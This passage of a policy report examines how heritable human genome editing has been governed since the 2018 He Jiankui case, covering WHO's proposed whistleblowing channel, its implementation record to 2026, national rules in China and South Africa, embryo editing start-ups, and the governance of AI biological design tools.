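The Associated Press obtained Mello's emails through a records request. Mello replied to the news of the pregnancy, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this", and added that He Jiankui was risking the child's health. According to *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show* (Choi and Marchione, 2019), Mello remained an adviser to the company for eight more months and resigned after the births became public.

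Michael Deem and Yu Jun were in the room when He Jiankui first asked couples for their consent, in June 2017. Deem had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, and Yu had co-founded the Beijing Genomics Institute, a large sequencing company. Yu told Cohen that he was chatting with Deem about something else and did not know that anyone would implant the embryos. Deem's lawyers said he never met the parents of the edited children. Williams writes in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that the news site STAT later reported that Deem had regularly received trial data, including the children's DNA sequences. Deem denies this.

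Some of these people knew early enough that a warning might have prevented a pregnancy. Porteus heard of the plan in January 2018, after a first attempt to transfer an edited embryo had failed but about three months before the pregnancy that produced the twins was confirmed. Those who heard of that pregnancy in April could not have prevented it, but a warning from them might have prevented the one that produced the third child, which was still in its early stages at the end of November. Chen and colleagues also think earlier disclosure could have stopped one or both pregnancies.

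### Why they kept quiet

Scientists who later explained their silence gave similar reasons. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) lists uncertainty about what He Jiankui intended, a belief that someone had talked him out of it, a duty to keep confidences and, most consistently, the lack of a global oversight body. Porteus argued that science depends on confidentiality, though the Center for Genetics and Society's *Recent Human Germline Editing News* describes him as somewhat conflicted about it.

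Alta Charo, who helped lead the Hong Kong summit, agreed that it was unclear how anyone could have raised a concern. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, made the same point and proposed an international body to receive reports. An American who suspects an American colleague of wrongdoing can go to the colleague's university or to a federal agency, but most of the people He Jiankui confided in worked outside China, had no position at his university and may not have known which Chinese authority was responsible.

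Kofler did not accept this as an excuse, because anyone worried enough could have written a blog post or gone to a dean, the NIH or a scientific society. The record partly supports her. Lombardi was looking for investors, Quake sent congratulations and Mello asked not to be told, and a WHO reporting channel is unlikely to have changed what any of them did. It would have been most useful to people like Porteus and Hurlbut, who objected strongly and thought that a private conversation was all they could do.

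The channel would also have helped to verify claims of ethics approval, which no individual could do. He Jiankui told Porteus that an ethics panel had approved the study, and Porteus had no practical way to check. An official could have asked the hospital for the minutes of the panel's meeting, which the hospital later said had never taken place. But the official would have needed to ask the right person, because the chair named on the approval had once been a director of Direct Genomics.

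Chen and colleagues consider whether the scientists who stayed silent share the blame. They concede that colleagues might have stopped working with anyone who broke a confidence, so the ordinary duty to help when helping is easy does not apply. They rely instead on professional codes, which require scientists to report misconduct even at some personal sacrifice. Once a person has a duty to act, they argue, doing nothing can count as a cause of the harm, as it does when a lifeguard lets a child drown. They add that complicity comes in degrees and that most of these scientists had no role in the study. The argument is convincing for those who knew of a pregnancy, but much weaker for those who had only heard the researcher talk about what he hoped to do.

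### What the Committee recommended

The Committee commissioned a report on whistleblowing and consulted specialists. WHO credits three authors for this report and another on the science of editing. Two of them worked at the Francis Crick Institute, a biology laboratory in London, so the third, independent consultant Nicola Perrin, presumably wrote the whistleblowing report. It is not among the publications on WHO's topic page. The Committee said its recommendation drew on the report and the consultations, but it did not separate the report's findings from its own.

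The Committee concluded that most barriers to speaking up are cultural and exist well beyond genome editing. It wanted universities and scientific bodies to make raising concerns normal, and it doubted that any single organisation could handle every case. It acknowledged little support for new mechanisms, partly because nobody had money for them, and advised building on existing ones.

Recommendation 5 therefore asks WHO's Science Division to lead a collaboration that would develop a confidential reporting channel with three parts:

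- a clear system for reporting
- a transparent process for investigating
- support and protection for those who raise concerns

WHO would receive the reports, at least at first, and pass each one to the partner best placed to investigate or impose discipline. The partners would include national regulators, ministries, science academies, journals, professional societies and funders.

Lovell-Badge's 2019 slides for WHO call for privacy for both the people who report wrongdoing and the people they accuse, but the 2021 recommendation mentions protection only for those raising concerns. A false accusation of making edited babies could end a career, so whoever built the channel would have to restore protection for the accused.

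Campaigners introduced the word "whistleblowing" to replace words such as "traitor" and "rat", but the Committee thought it had become an insult itself and that "speaking up" might be better. The Committee also said that the word had technical limitations, but did not explain them. Chen and colleagues describe one that applies here. A whistleblower is normally an insider who complains within an organisation before going outside it, but He Jiankui's confidants were mostly outsiders. A scientist who thinks only employees can be whistleblowers may not realise that the channel is open to anyone else.

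The Committee also wanted a channel for emerging technologies in general. Fear of retaliation and uncertainty about whom to tell are similar in every field, and an office that handles only genome editing might go years without a serious case. A broader channel could also take reports about AI tools that design biological material. But the formal recommendation covers only human genome editing, so WHO is free to ignore the broader proposal.

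### Following one report

Suppose an embryologist in Sweden receives an email from a former colleague who now runs a fertility clinic abroad. He writes that he will transfer edited embryos to a patient next month. She decides to report this through the proposed channel.

1. **She writes to WHO.** This needs no government's help, but she has to know that the channel exists and trust WHO with her name.
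2. **WHO staff judge whether the report is credible.** They can consult outside specialists without asking any state. The Committee set no standard of evidence and no deadline, and here they have a month.
3. **WHO chooses who should receive it.** Journals, funders and academies can act without a government, but a clinic that lives on patients' fees may not care what they do. Only a regulator or ministry can stop the transfer.
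4. **The national authority investigates.** From here on everything depends on the state where the clinic is. Its officials have to want to act and have the power to enter the clinic and read its records. If the country has no provision on heritable editing, the clinic may be breaking no specific rule.
5. **Somebody imposes a penalty.** The state can close the clinic or prosecute. If it does neither, a medical board in another country could still withdraw a licence that the doctor holds there.
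6. **Somebody protects the embryologist.** That falls to Swedish law and her employer, while a nurse inside the clinic would need protection from the host country. WHO can keep a name secret, but a man who told only five people about his plan may guess which of them reported him.

At the launch in July 2021, WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said WHO could demand action from a country's authorities after receiving a report, according to Manila Bulletin's *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021). WHO cannot compel a government to act, and the Committee did not describe what should happen if a government ignored the request.

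The channel would still be worth having in the many cases where a government does want to act. In 2018 the Chinese authorities acted within days of the news, and they might plausibly have acted on a private warning from WHO. The geneticist George Church suspects that they already knew, because China watches its citizens closely and He Jiankui was not especially secretive, but he offered no direct evidence. If he is right, a report to Beijing would have achieved nothing.

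### Pressure without a channel

Lovell-Badge told reporters at the launch that scientists planning controversial editing experiments in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey had come under pressure not to proceed, according to Medical Xpress. He concluded that a more formal mechanism was needed, though the cases could also suggest that the world was managing without one.

The Russian case is presumably that of Denis Rebrikov, who had announced his plans himself. Medical Xpress gives no names or dates for the other two and does not identify who applied the pressure, so readers cannot tell how close those experiments were to happening or whether the pressure stopped them. The sample is also skewed, since colleagues can pressure a scientist only if they know what he is planning.

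He Jiankui's case shows the limits of persuasion more clearly than Rebrikov's. Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut all tried to dissuade He, who listened politely and carried on. None of them could threaten him with any penalty. Rebrikov, by contrast, faced a health ministry that had publicly called his plan premature. Informal pressure seems to work best when an authority also knows about the plan, and the Committee wanted the channel to inform the authorities.

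### The 2024 study

*Governing with public engagement* (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail. The researchers interviewed 30 experts on genome editing and used the answers to write scenarios of how the technology might develop. They then put the scenarios to 150 members of the American public in four forums, in Phoenix, Boston, Waco and online. The researchers and some of the experts used the discussions to write proposals.

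Participants hoped that genome editing would treat disease and worried about cost, unintended effects and rogue actors. When they discussed who should govern it, the most prominent theme was a new global body formed by the countries that research and practise genome editing. They also expected scientists to help with oversight. This is good evidence that a fairly small and mostly liberal or moderate group of Americans wanted somebody to watch for another case like He Jiankui's, but it doesn't show that the public favours a particular reporting system, because the experts designed that part.

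The experts considered two main designs. In one, the big research funders would create a global version of the US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with research misconduct. Institutions that take the funders' money for research on patients would appoint "mandatory reporters", who would have to report listed acts such as editing an embryo with the intention of implanting it. This duty might have covered some of He Jiankui's foreign confidants through their universities. In the other design, WHO would receive "expressions of concern" and pass the serious ones to national bodies with powers to investigate and punish. Some interviewees suggested involving the FBI, but the experts rejected this because research misconduct is often not a crime.

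The 2024 proposal favored the handoff through WHO, which is close to what the Committee had recommended. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two of the paper's authors, Charo and Hervé Chneiweiss, were on the Committee. The Committee wanted confidential reports, in which WHO could know the sender and keep the name secret, while the 2024 proposal is for anonymous ones. Anonymity would reassure a frightened junior colleague, but it makes follow-up questions harder to ask, and the first report of a secret experiment will rarely contain enough to act on.

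Barlevy and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Rivals could use the system to settle scores, and formal investigations are cumbersome. People who fear for their reputations may stay away, and those who come forward need protection from retaliation. Somebody has to make a final ruling, and members of the public would have no obvious way to raise a concern. Barlevy and colleagues also see no way to report a country that knowingly lets its scientists proceed, which is the weakness at the fourth step of the Swedish example.

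Others have supported the idea in general terms. Nicol and colleagues advised governments to consider backing the recommendation. Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics called a coordinated approach to whistleblowing much needed, but wondered whether any mechanism would be enough, in the Council's *Nuffield Council welcomes new international guidance on governance of human genome editing*.

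### No trace of a channel by late 2026

UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* reported in July 2021 that WHO would gather participants to develop the mechanism. There is no public trace of what followed. In May 2026 WHO's page on human genome editing listed the Committee's reports, the Registry and the Director-General's 2019 statement, but no reporting channel and no address for concerns. It still described the reporting of illegal or unsafe research as a challenge. WHO may have held meetings without announcing them, but people cannot use a channel they cannot find. The 2024 paper also suggests that no channel was set up, since two former Committee members were still proposing a WHO reporting agency as a first step.

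A recent case in Shanghai shows how such matters come to light instead. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a rare neurodevelopmental disorder died a week after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment. This may well be the single-patient trial that Li and Li found in ClinicalTrials.gov. The hospital's ethics committee halted the study within days, and the hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority. The team published its research in *Nature* in February 2026 without mentioning her death.

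CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks faulty research, exposed the omission in July 2026 using official documents and the parents' account. In November the Shanghai authorities announced that two researchers had lost their posts. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) reports that the authorities' investigators found the team had not promptly passed on a worrying safety report from primate tests.

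A confidential channel might have brought in the parents' complaint sooner. But a local authority had already fined the hospital, and the lead researcher faced no public sanction until journalists published the story. If WHO had received a complaint and passed it privately to the same authority, the result might have been the same. The Committee asked for a transparent investigation but did not say whether WHO could publish a complaint that a government ignored.

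## What had been carried out by 2026

In its ninth recommendation, the Committee asked WHO's Science Division to review progress on the other eight. The review was to start within three years and take no more than 18 months. It would cover changes in science and society, how well WHO had carried out the recommendations, and their effects. WHO published the Recommendations on 12 July 2021, so the Science Division should have started by July 2024 and finished by about 12 January 2026.

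Borham and colleagues found that WHO had published no assessment by the end of 2025. WHO's page on human genome editing still listed none in May 2026, and there is no sign of one since. By early December 2026 the review was almost 11 months behind the Committee's timetable. WHO had never formally adopted that timetable, because it published the Recommendations as the Committee's views. Staff may have begun a review without announcing it.

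Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics doubted the timetable from the start. In July 2021 he pointed out that WHO would first have to circulate the texts, help countries build capacity, convene eight international meetings and agree on a set of values. Nobody outside WHO was responsible for asking for the result of the review, which the Committee had given to the Science Division. The division was also supposed to organise the regional meetings and lead the work on the reporting channel, so it would have been reviewing its own work.

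### The record on each recommendation

| Area | What the Committee asked for | What the public could see by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The Director-General repeats his 2019 advice and speaks about access to somatic treatments | WHO's page still relies on the 2019 statement |
| International collaboration | A continuing process, a meeting of regulators and meetings in all six regions | One regional webinar, and workshops for regulators on a wider group of therapies |
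| Registries | Five changes to the Registry | The Registry, without the changes |
| Research and medical travel | A statement that research belongs only where there is a policy and oversight | No statement |
| Wrongdoing | A confidential reporting channel | No channel |
| Intellectual property | A meeting of patent holders | No record of one |
| Education, engagement and empowerment | A UN working group on frontier technologies | No record of one |
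| Values | One set of ethical values for all WHO's expert committees | None on the genome editing page |
| Review | A report by about January 2026 | No report |

Much of the right-hand column is based on WHO's own page, which lists no work on genome editing after July 2021. Organisations often don't keep such pages up to date, so the table may miss a private meeting or a document filed elsewhere. But several of the recommendations were for public acts, such as a statement by the Director-General, which could not persuade anyone if nobody could find it.

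Jamie Metzl, an American writer on technology who sat on the Committee, reached a similar judgement. In a 2026 post about embryo research, he acknowledged "some meaningful progress" since the Committee reported but wrote that "far too little has happened". He has campaigned for decades for a worldwide discussion of genome editing, so his standard is high, but he also had good reason to point to successes.

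### The meetings

The Committee wanted regulators, scientists, patient groups and civil society organisations to meet in each of WHO's six regions, and the results to inform the international discussion. In July 2021 UN News reported a smaller commitment from WHO, which would lead regional webinars on regional and local needs.

The webinar for the Americas took place on 17 September 2021 and lasted an hour. The Pan American Health Organization, which acts as WHO's regional office there, published the programme in *WHO virtual seminar for the Region of the Americas. Human genome editing* (2021). After 15 minutes of welcomes, three Committee members had 20 minutes to present two long reports. The remaining 25 minutes were for a Chilean bioethicist's response and audience questions, including on the next steps for a region of 35 countries. A webinar like this can make people aware of the reports,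 but it is a poor way to find out what patients or regulators in the region want.

WHO had a more ambitious plan in 2023. Paris Peace Forum's *WHO Human Genome Editing Framework* (2023), a listing by an annual conference that promotes international projects, describes WHO as developing a model for putting the Framework into practice region by region. Neighbouring countries would share experience and get help revising their rules. This was sensible because many countries have too few regulators to write such rules alone. The listing gives no results, and WHO's page doesn't mention the project.

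A photograph from WHO's Uganda office illustrates the listing, and The Conversation reported that year that Uganda planned to pilot the genome editing Framework. But in December, WHO (2023) described a Ugandan pilot of a different text, its guidance on biological risks and research that could be misused. Officials held a three-day workshop on that guidance in Kampala in November. Uganda may have planned two pilots, or reporters may have confused two WHO frameworks with similar names. There is no published evidence that Uganda piloted the genome editing Framework.

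The Committee probably influenced that wider guidance, since WHO's chief scientist wrote in 2021 that the Committee's reports were "already informing" the organisation's work on responsible use of the life sciences.

The recommended meeting of regulators was meant to consider whether countries could agree on common rules for genome editing, what help they needed, and where they could harmonise. The closest WHO came to holding this meeting was a series of workshops on regulating human cells, tissues and advanced therapies, a category that includes gene therapy. According to a WHO summary, the first took place in Oman in 2024 and the second lasted three days, with the African Union's development agency among the participants. Regulators compared their plans and discussed how to bring their rules closer together. The workshops are useful for somatic editing, but they dealt with medical products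 in general, and their stated aims did not include an agreement on heritable editing.

### The statements that WHO did not make

Most of the recommendations needed staff and money, but the first step in the fourth was for the Director-General to state that genome-editing research should take place only in countries with a policy and oversight. The Committee thought WHO could show this kind of leadership quickly. WHO's page lists only one policy statement by the Director-General on genome editing, from July 2019.

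The difficulty may have been political, though this is only a guess at the Director-General's reasons. He would have been telling governments without rules on embryo research, many of them European, to stop research that their own laws did not forbid, while asking them to fund WHO. Cost cannot have been the main obstacle.

The UN working group also depended on a request from the Director-General, this time to the UN Secretary-General. The group would have brought UN agencies together to lead a global discussion of new technologies and write a report on their ethics. UN News reported in 2021 that WHO would work with other agencies on such a discussion and put reliable information online. WHO's page mentions neither the request nor the group. Without the group, no body was responsible for the questions that genome editing shares with other new technologies.

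### WHO's money

The United States, WHO's largest funder, contributed about $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023. President Trump ordered a withdrawal on 20 January 2025, during the review period, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, ten days after the review should have ended. In May 2025 WHO's member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the $5.3 billion WHO first proposed. That November, WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

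These cuts make WHO much less likely to complete the work, but they do not explain why so little happened before 2025. The review should have begun six months before the American order, and the regional meetings could have started in 2021. The pandemic better explains the delay in the first two years.

WHO has also continued related work since the cuts. In May 2026 officials from African countries met in Accra to discuss genetic technologies that could reduce the number of mosquitoes or stop them from spreading malaria and dengue. WHO Africa reports that the officials tested a toolkit that WHO had developed with the OECD for governing new technologies before they are in use. The Committee had wanted something similar for genome editing. This suggests that WHO was short of money and that genome editing had also become a lower priority.

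### China's 2024 guidelines

National governments had done more than WHO. China added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code in May 2020 and passed a new criminal law that December. Both came before the Framework, so it cannot have caused them.

On 8 July 2024 a medical subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee issued guidelines on human genome editing research. Zou and colleagues quote the main rule, that any clinical research on heritable editing is "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. Researchers could propose it only once they understood the risks, benefits and alternatives, had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness, and had broad social consensus. Even then, the authorities would have to evaluate each proposal strictly.

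The word "irresponsible" also appears in the Committee's finding of March 2019, but the Committee set no conditions. The conditions in the guidelines are largely those of the 2015 summit, which China's academy of sciences co-hosted. Zhai Xiaomei, the Committee's Chinese member, might have brought some of its ideas to China, but there is no evidence that this happened. Zou and colleagues mention the Framework in their history of the subject but attribute China's reforms to the He Jiankui case.

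They also find the new guidelines friendlier to scientific innovation than earlier Chinese policy. Several agencies still share responsibility for the field, and none clearly leads. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes China as an example of a common pattern in which governments redesign their institutions after a scandal rather than before. An international framework exists largely to help countries act earlier, but China is a poor test of whether the Framework could do that because the scandal had already happened there.

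### South Africa's reversal

South Africa is a better test, because its officials wrote new rules after the Framework appeared and without a domestic scandal. The country also had unusually close links with the Committee, whose members included Edwin Cameron and Jantina de Vries.

In May 2024 the South African government released research ethics guidelines by the National Health Research Ethics Council. They set out a regulated route for research on heritable editing and raised the possibility that children with edited genomes might eventually be born. Zou and colleagues thought the tone was more encouraging than in other countries. Academic critics focused their criticism on the possibility of edited children, and the Council backed down in July 2025. Borham and colleagues write that it revoked the guidelines, but Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable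 genome editing* (2026) reports more precisely that it withdrew only the section on heritable editing.

Borham and colleagues blame the withdrawal on how the Council wrote the guidelines. It had consulted research ethics committees but not scientists more widely or the public, so the guidelines had few defenders when the criticism came. The Council would probably have consulted more widely if it had used the Framework as intended, so this is weak evidence that the Framework did not shape the 2024 text. Borham and colleagues do not connect the withdrawal with WHO either.

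In October 2026 a national dialogue in Pretoria began the wider consultation that critics had wanted. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and an advocate discussed when, if ever, South Africa should permit heritable editing. They could not agree on what the present law means. The National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning, and experts dispute whether the same section covers editing. The Council holds that neither the Act nor its 2024 guidelines authorised heritable editing as a treatment.

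Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued that the protection of reproductive choice in South Africa's constitution should cover heritable editing, so that the state would have to justify restricting it. He drew on a recent South African court ruling about choosing a child's sex through IVF for non-medical reasons. The participants in the dialogue reached no decision and agreed that the public should have more say before one is made. The Framework recommends that countries proceed this way, but the dialogue grew out of a domestic argument, and Wits University presents it as such.

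### The embryo studies of 2026

By mid-2026, two teams had tried base editing, which avoids cutting both strands of the DNA, in human embryos that IVF patients had donated for research. Neither team intended to start a pregnancy.

Kathy Niakan's team at the University of Cambridge used base editing to learn what the gene NANOG does. They found that it is central to establishing the first cells that become the fetus and the placenta, and published the study in *Nature* on 25 June. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia University did work closer to medical use, editing newly fertilised eggs to change either PCSK9, which regulates cholesterol, or HBG, a gene for fetal haemoglobin. Egli chose these genes because researchers had already studied them thoroughly as targets for somatic treatments. PCSK9 is also the gene He Jiankui named in his second registry entry.

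In *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, a CNN report from July 2026, Hunt writes that both teams caused less chromosome damage than earlier researchers had with CRISPR-Cas9. Both also found off-target changes, and mosaicism in some embryos. Egli compared the work to a long stairway and said his team had climbed the first few steps. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took no part in either study, said that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos was a "non-starter", but that she now believed treating IVF embryos might one day be possible.

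The studies removed one objection to heritable editing but not the hardest one. Speakers in Pretoria repeated in October 2026 that a clinic still cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, added that any trial of a pregnancy requires creating a real pregnancy and a real child.

Base editing also has its own risks. Bao and colleagues list accidental changes to letters next to the target, and to RNA as well as DNA. A regulator whose tests look for the large deletions caused by CRISPR-Cas9 could miss these errors and wrongly conclude that the newer tool is safe. Bao and colleagues recommend that regulators revise their standards of evidence for each kind of editor as data come in. If WHO had kept to the timetable, its review would still have ended before these two studies appeared, but after companies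 had begun to invest.

### The companies

In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. That June about 100 people, including scientists, investors and prospective parents, met in Berkeley, California, to discuss genetic engineering of embryos. Some were interested in preventing disease and some in producing more intelligent or resilient children. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, had worked in the field for six years and seen no sign that people wanted to take it to the clinic until several companies appeared at once.

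Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie attributed the closure to a conflict between the founders and started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. NPR visited its laboratory for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin stores frozen embryos donated by couples whose families have serious genetic diseases. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editors can correct the faulty genes. They are also testing editors designed with the help of AI. These tests use non-embryonic cells that carry disease mutations.

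Tie was personally involved with He Jiankui, the scientist in the 2018 case, after his release from prison. She says he has no part in Origin. She promises to move slowly, with independent oversight, and hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the FDA considering edited embryos. Preventive, in San Francisco, is doing similar work. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while somatic gene therapies often cost millions. If he is right, a small clinic could sell embryo editing cheaply.

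Some families want embryo editing. Nicole and Asaf Ezra donated embryos to Origin and invested in it. Nicole Ezra has an inherited condition that causes intestinal growths that can turn cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple used IVF and testing to find an unaffected embryo without editing, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Their case is harder to dismiss than that of He Jiankui's volunteers, because the disease is genetic and serious. But editing would mainly give couples like them more usable embryos, which is a weaker justification than having no alternative.

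Two former Committee members raised concerns with NPR. Robin Lovell-Badge thought the company was giving people false hope and might rush into a mistake that would set back the field. Alta Charo feared "genome-editing tourism", similar to the Committee's hypothetical case of a clinic selling edited babies. By 2026 companies were developing what such a clinic would need, and none of their work was in the Registry.

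### The ten-year moratorium call

In May 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies. Many of their members develop somatic treatments, so they have an interest in keeping the public from confusing those treatments with edited babies. Another scandal could frighten off patients, regulators and investors.

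The proposal resembled the one Eric Lander's group made in 2019 but would last twice as long. It also had an expiry date, unlike the Director-General's 2019 advice, which rests on the words "at this time". Mills observed in 2021 that such a position needs continual reaffirming, which takes more commitment than maintaining a treaty. When private associations called for a halt six years after the advice, WHO's page still listed the original statement as the organization's position.

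Like WHO, the three organisations cannot bind a company that does not belong to them, but they can make it harder for such a company to hire people, publish and raise money from investors who also fund somatic treatments. Start-ups remained interested in embryo editing in 2026 despite this pressure, although neither Origin nor Preventive is known to have begun a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

### Did soft law work?

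By December 2026 no government had approved heritable editing, and no further births of edited children had become public. WHO may deserve some of the credit, since the Russian health ministry cited its position in 2019 and Chinese officials now use the same word as the Committee. Bao and colleagues write that soft law can tolerate scientific uncertainty, which suits a technology that keeps changing.

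However, the absence of approvals is only weak evidence that heritable editing has stopped. No government had approved it before 2018 either, and He Jiankui went ahead without approval. Stopping people like him would mean preventing secret pregnancies, which nobody can count. A clinic with no interest in publishing could have produced an edited child since 2018 without anyone outside knowing.

National law is a strong rival explanation. The bans counted in the 2020 survey all came before the Framework, and some, such as the American funding clause, came before the Committee. Tie's plans also support this explanation, since she says she has to change an act of Congress and does not mention WHO's advice as an obstacle. Bao and colleagues conclude that, in practice, control depends mostly on national law, and that the WHO texts can guide governments but cannot ensure that they act.

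Technical risk also discouraged people who might have ignored both. A clinic would face ruin if the genetic cure it sold to parents harmed their child, and He Jiankui's prison sentence was a further warning. Demand is small as well.

No clinic is known to have offered edited embryos in any of the 18 surveyed countries with no provision on heritable editing. Law cannot be what held clinics back there. Scientific disapproval may have deterred them, or nobody may yet have been able to do the procedure well enough to sell it. Nothing published so far distinguishes between these explanations.

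WHO's wider record of moral persuasion is discouraging. The Committee had cited the Director-General's January 2021 warning about vaccines as one that seemed to get results. In July 2021, TRT World's *WHO committee calls for global database of human gene editing research* reported that fewer than 2% of the more than 3 billion doses given since the warning had gone to people in poor countries. Vaccines are a harder case, because rich countries had to give up something they badly wanted. Few governments want edited babies, so soft law should do better when it only asks states to maintain their existing opposition.

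WHO's advice visibly strengthened one ministry's decision in 2019 and may have helped elsewhere, but national bans and the danger of the procedure probably account for most of the restraint. The danger is already shrinking, and legislators can change the bans. The American ban is especially vulnerable because Congress has to renew it every year. If it lapsed, the FDA could consider an application from a company like Origin. WHO advises regulators to refuse such applications, but the United States has left the organisation.

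## AI biological design tools and how the problem of governing them differs

Origin Genomics, the New York start-up that hopes to show embryo editing can be safe, tests editors that scientists designed with the help of AI. AI biological design tools are models that learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. Researchers use them mainly to understand disease and invent medicines. Governments worry about a small part of what the tools can do, which a skilled person could use to cause serious harm before the authorities knew.

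### What the tools do and who makes them

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chain alone. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes its accuracy as close to that of experiments for many proteins. With other models, a scientist describes the shape or function she wants, and the model proposes a chain that might have it.

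ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, can do both. Its developers trained it on billions of natural proteins, hiding parts of each one for the model to fill in. A model that does this well has learned which amino acids tend to occur together in working proteins. Lu and Lewis's *Governance strategies for biological AI* describes such systems as language models trained on biological sequences, whereas GPT models are trained on human writing.

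The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, worked with several partners to train the AI model Evo 2 on about nine trillion DNA letters from organisms of every kind. The model learned to predict each letter from the ones before it, so it can write new sequences up to the length of a bacterium's genome. Researchers can also use it to judge whether a patient's mutation is likely to cause disease.

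A computer-designed sequence is weak evidence of what a design tool can do until someone makes and tests it. On 6 August 2026 *Science* published work by researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute who used Evo models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and they might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. They are also among the simplest viruses known, and most of the designs failed, so the result is far from showing that the models can design any virus to order.

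Testing is getting faster too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tried more than 36,000 recipes for a standard protein in six rounds. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that ingredient costs fell from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

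A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, but many research groups in many countries build biological tools, which cost much less to train. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written soon after the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, Halstead named the three largest he could identify: ESM3, Meta's Galactica and xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap. He observed that developers let anyone download the vast majority of the leading tools, partly because biomedical scientists have long expected one another to share their methods.

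### What policy specialists fear

Most public worry about AI and biological weapons has been about chatbots, which might teach a novice what experts already know. Halstead distinguishes this from the risk of design tools, which could help experts go beyond current knowledge and make something more dangerous than anything in nature. He thinks most biological tools pose limited risks. Thousands of people can already make a virus from scratch without AI, so a tool's risk depends on how much it adds to that ability.

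In 2024 Halstead argued that novices were unlikely to use the tools successfully because doing so required knowledge of both biology and programming. He wrote that general AI systems might remove that barrier by choosing the right tool and running it for the user, but he judged them too immature. That judgement is now out of date, since general models write and run complex software with little help. The need for laboratory skill remains more of a barrier.

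In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders. They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to obtaining biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". The AI companies have an interest in such a law, because it puts the work on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. But leaders of American DNA companies signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

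Lu and Lewis accept that the danger is real but object to making it the centre of policy. They argue that governments that ask only how to reduce risk while hindering research as little as possible neglect what markets will not pay for, such as new antibiotics and treatments for ultra-rare diseases. They want public money for these, and official tests so that each developer doesn't have to invent its own.

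There is little public evidence on the size of the risk. Halstead found no published assessment of how much the design tools add to it, and he expected much of the work on this to stay secret or heavily redacted because it could itself be misused. That precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking either alarming or reassuring claims. In the case of the edited babies, critics could point out flaws in He Jiankui's slides within days.

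### The controls in late 2026

Some controls are voluntary. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI signed a set of commitments, including one to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This is soft law, which influences scientists who care what their colleagues think.

Some developers also leave viruses out of their training data. The Evo 2 team excluded those that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and EvolutionaryScale filtered viral sequences out of the data for the version of ESM3 that it released for download. A model trained on little data about such viruses should be worse at designing them, but it will also be less useful to vaccine developers. Halstead warns that users can generally strip the safeguards from any model they can download.

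By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger protection once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. All three frameworks included biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its latest model might give dangerous knowledge to someone seeking such a weapon, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. A company can make a model refuse requests when the model runs on the company's own computers, but its framework does not apply to a protein model that a university publishes.

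Testing is also harder for design tools than for chatbots. Chatbot developers use red-teaming, which means testing a model for weaknesses by trying to make it produce harmful answers. They usually look for information that experts already have, but testers of a design tool might create new dangerous information, and they could confirm that it was real only through experiments that nobody should run. Lu and Lewis suggest safer substitutes, such as standard questions, expert review and comparisons of what people achieve with and without the model.

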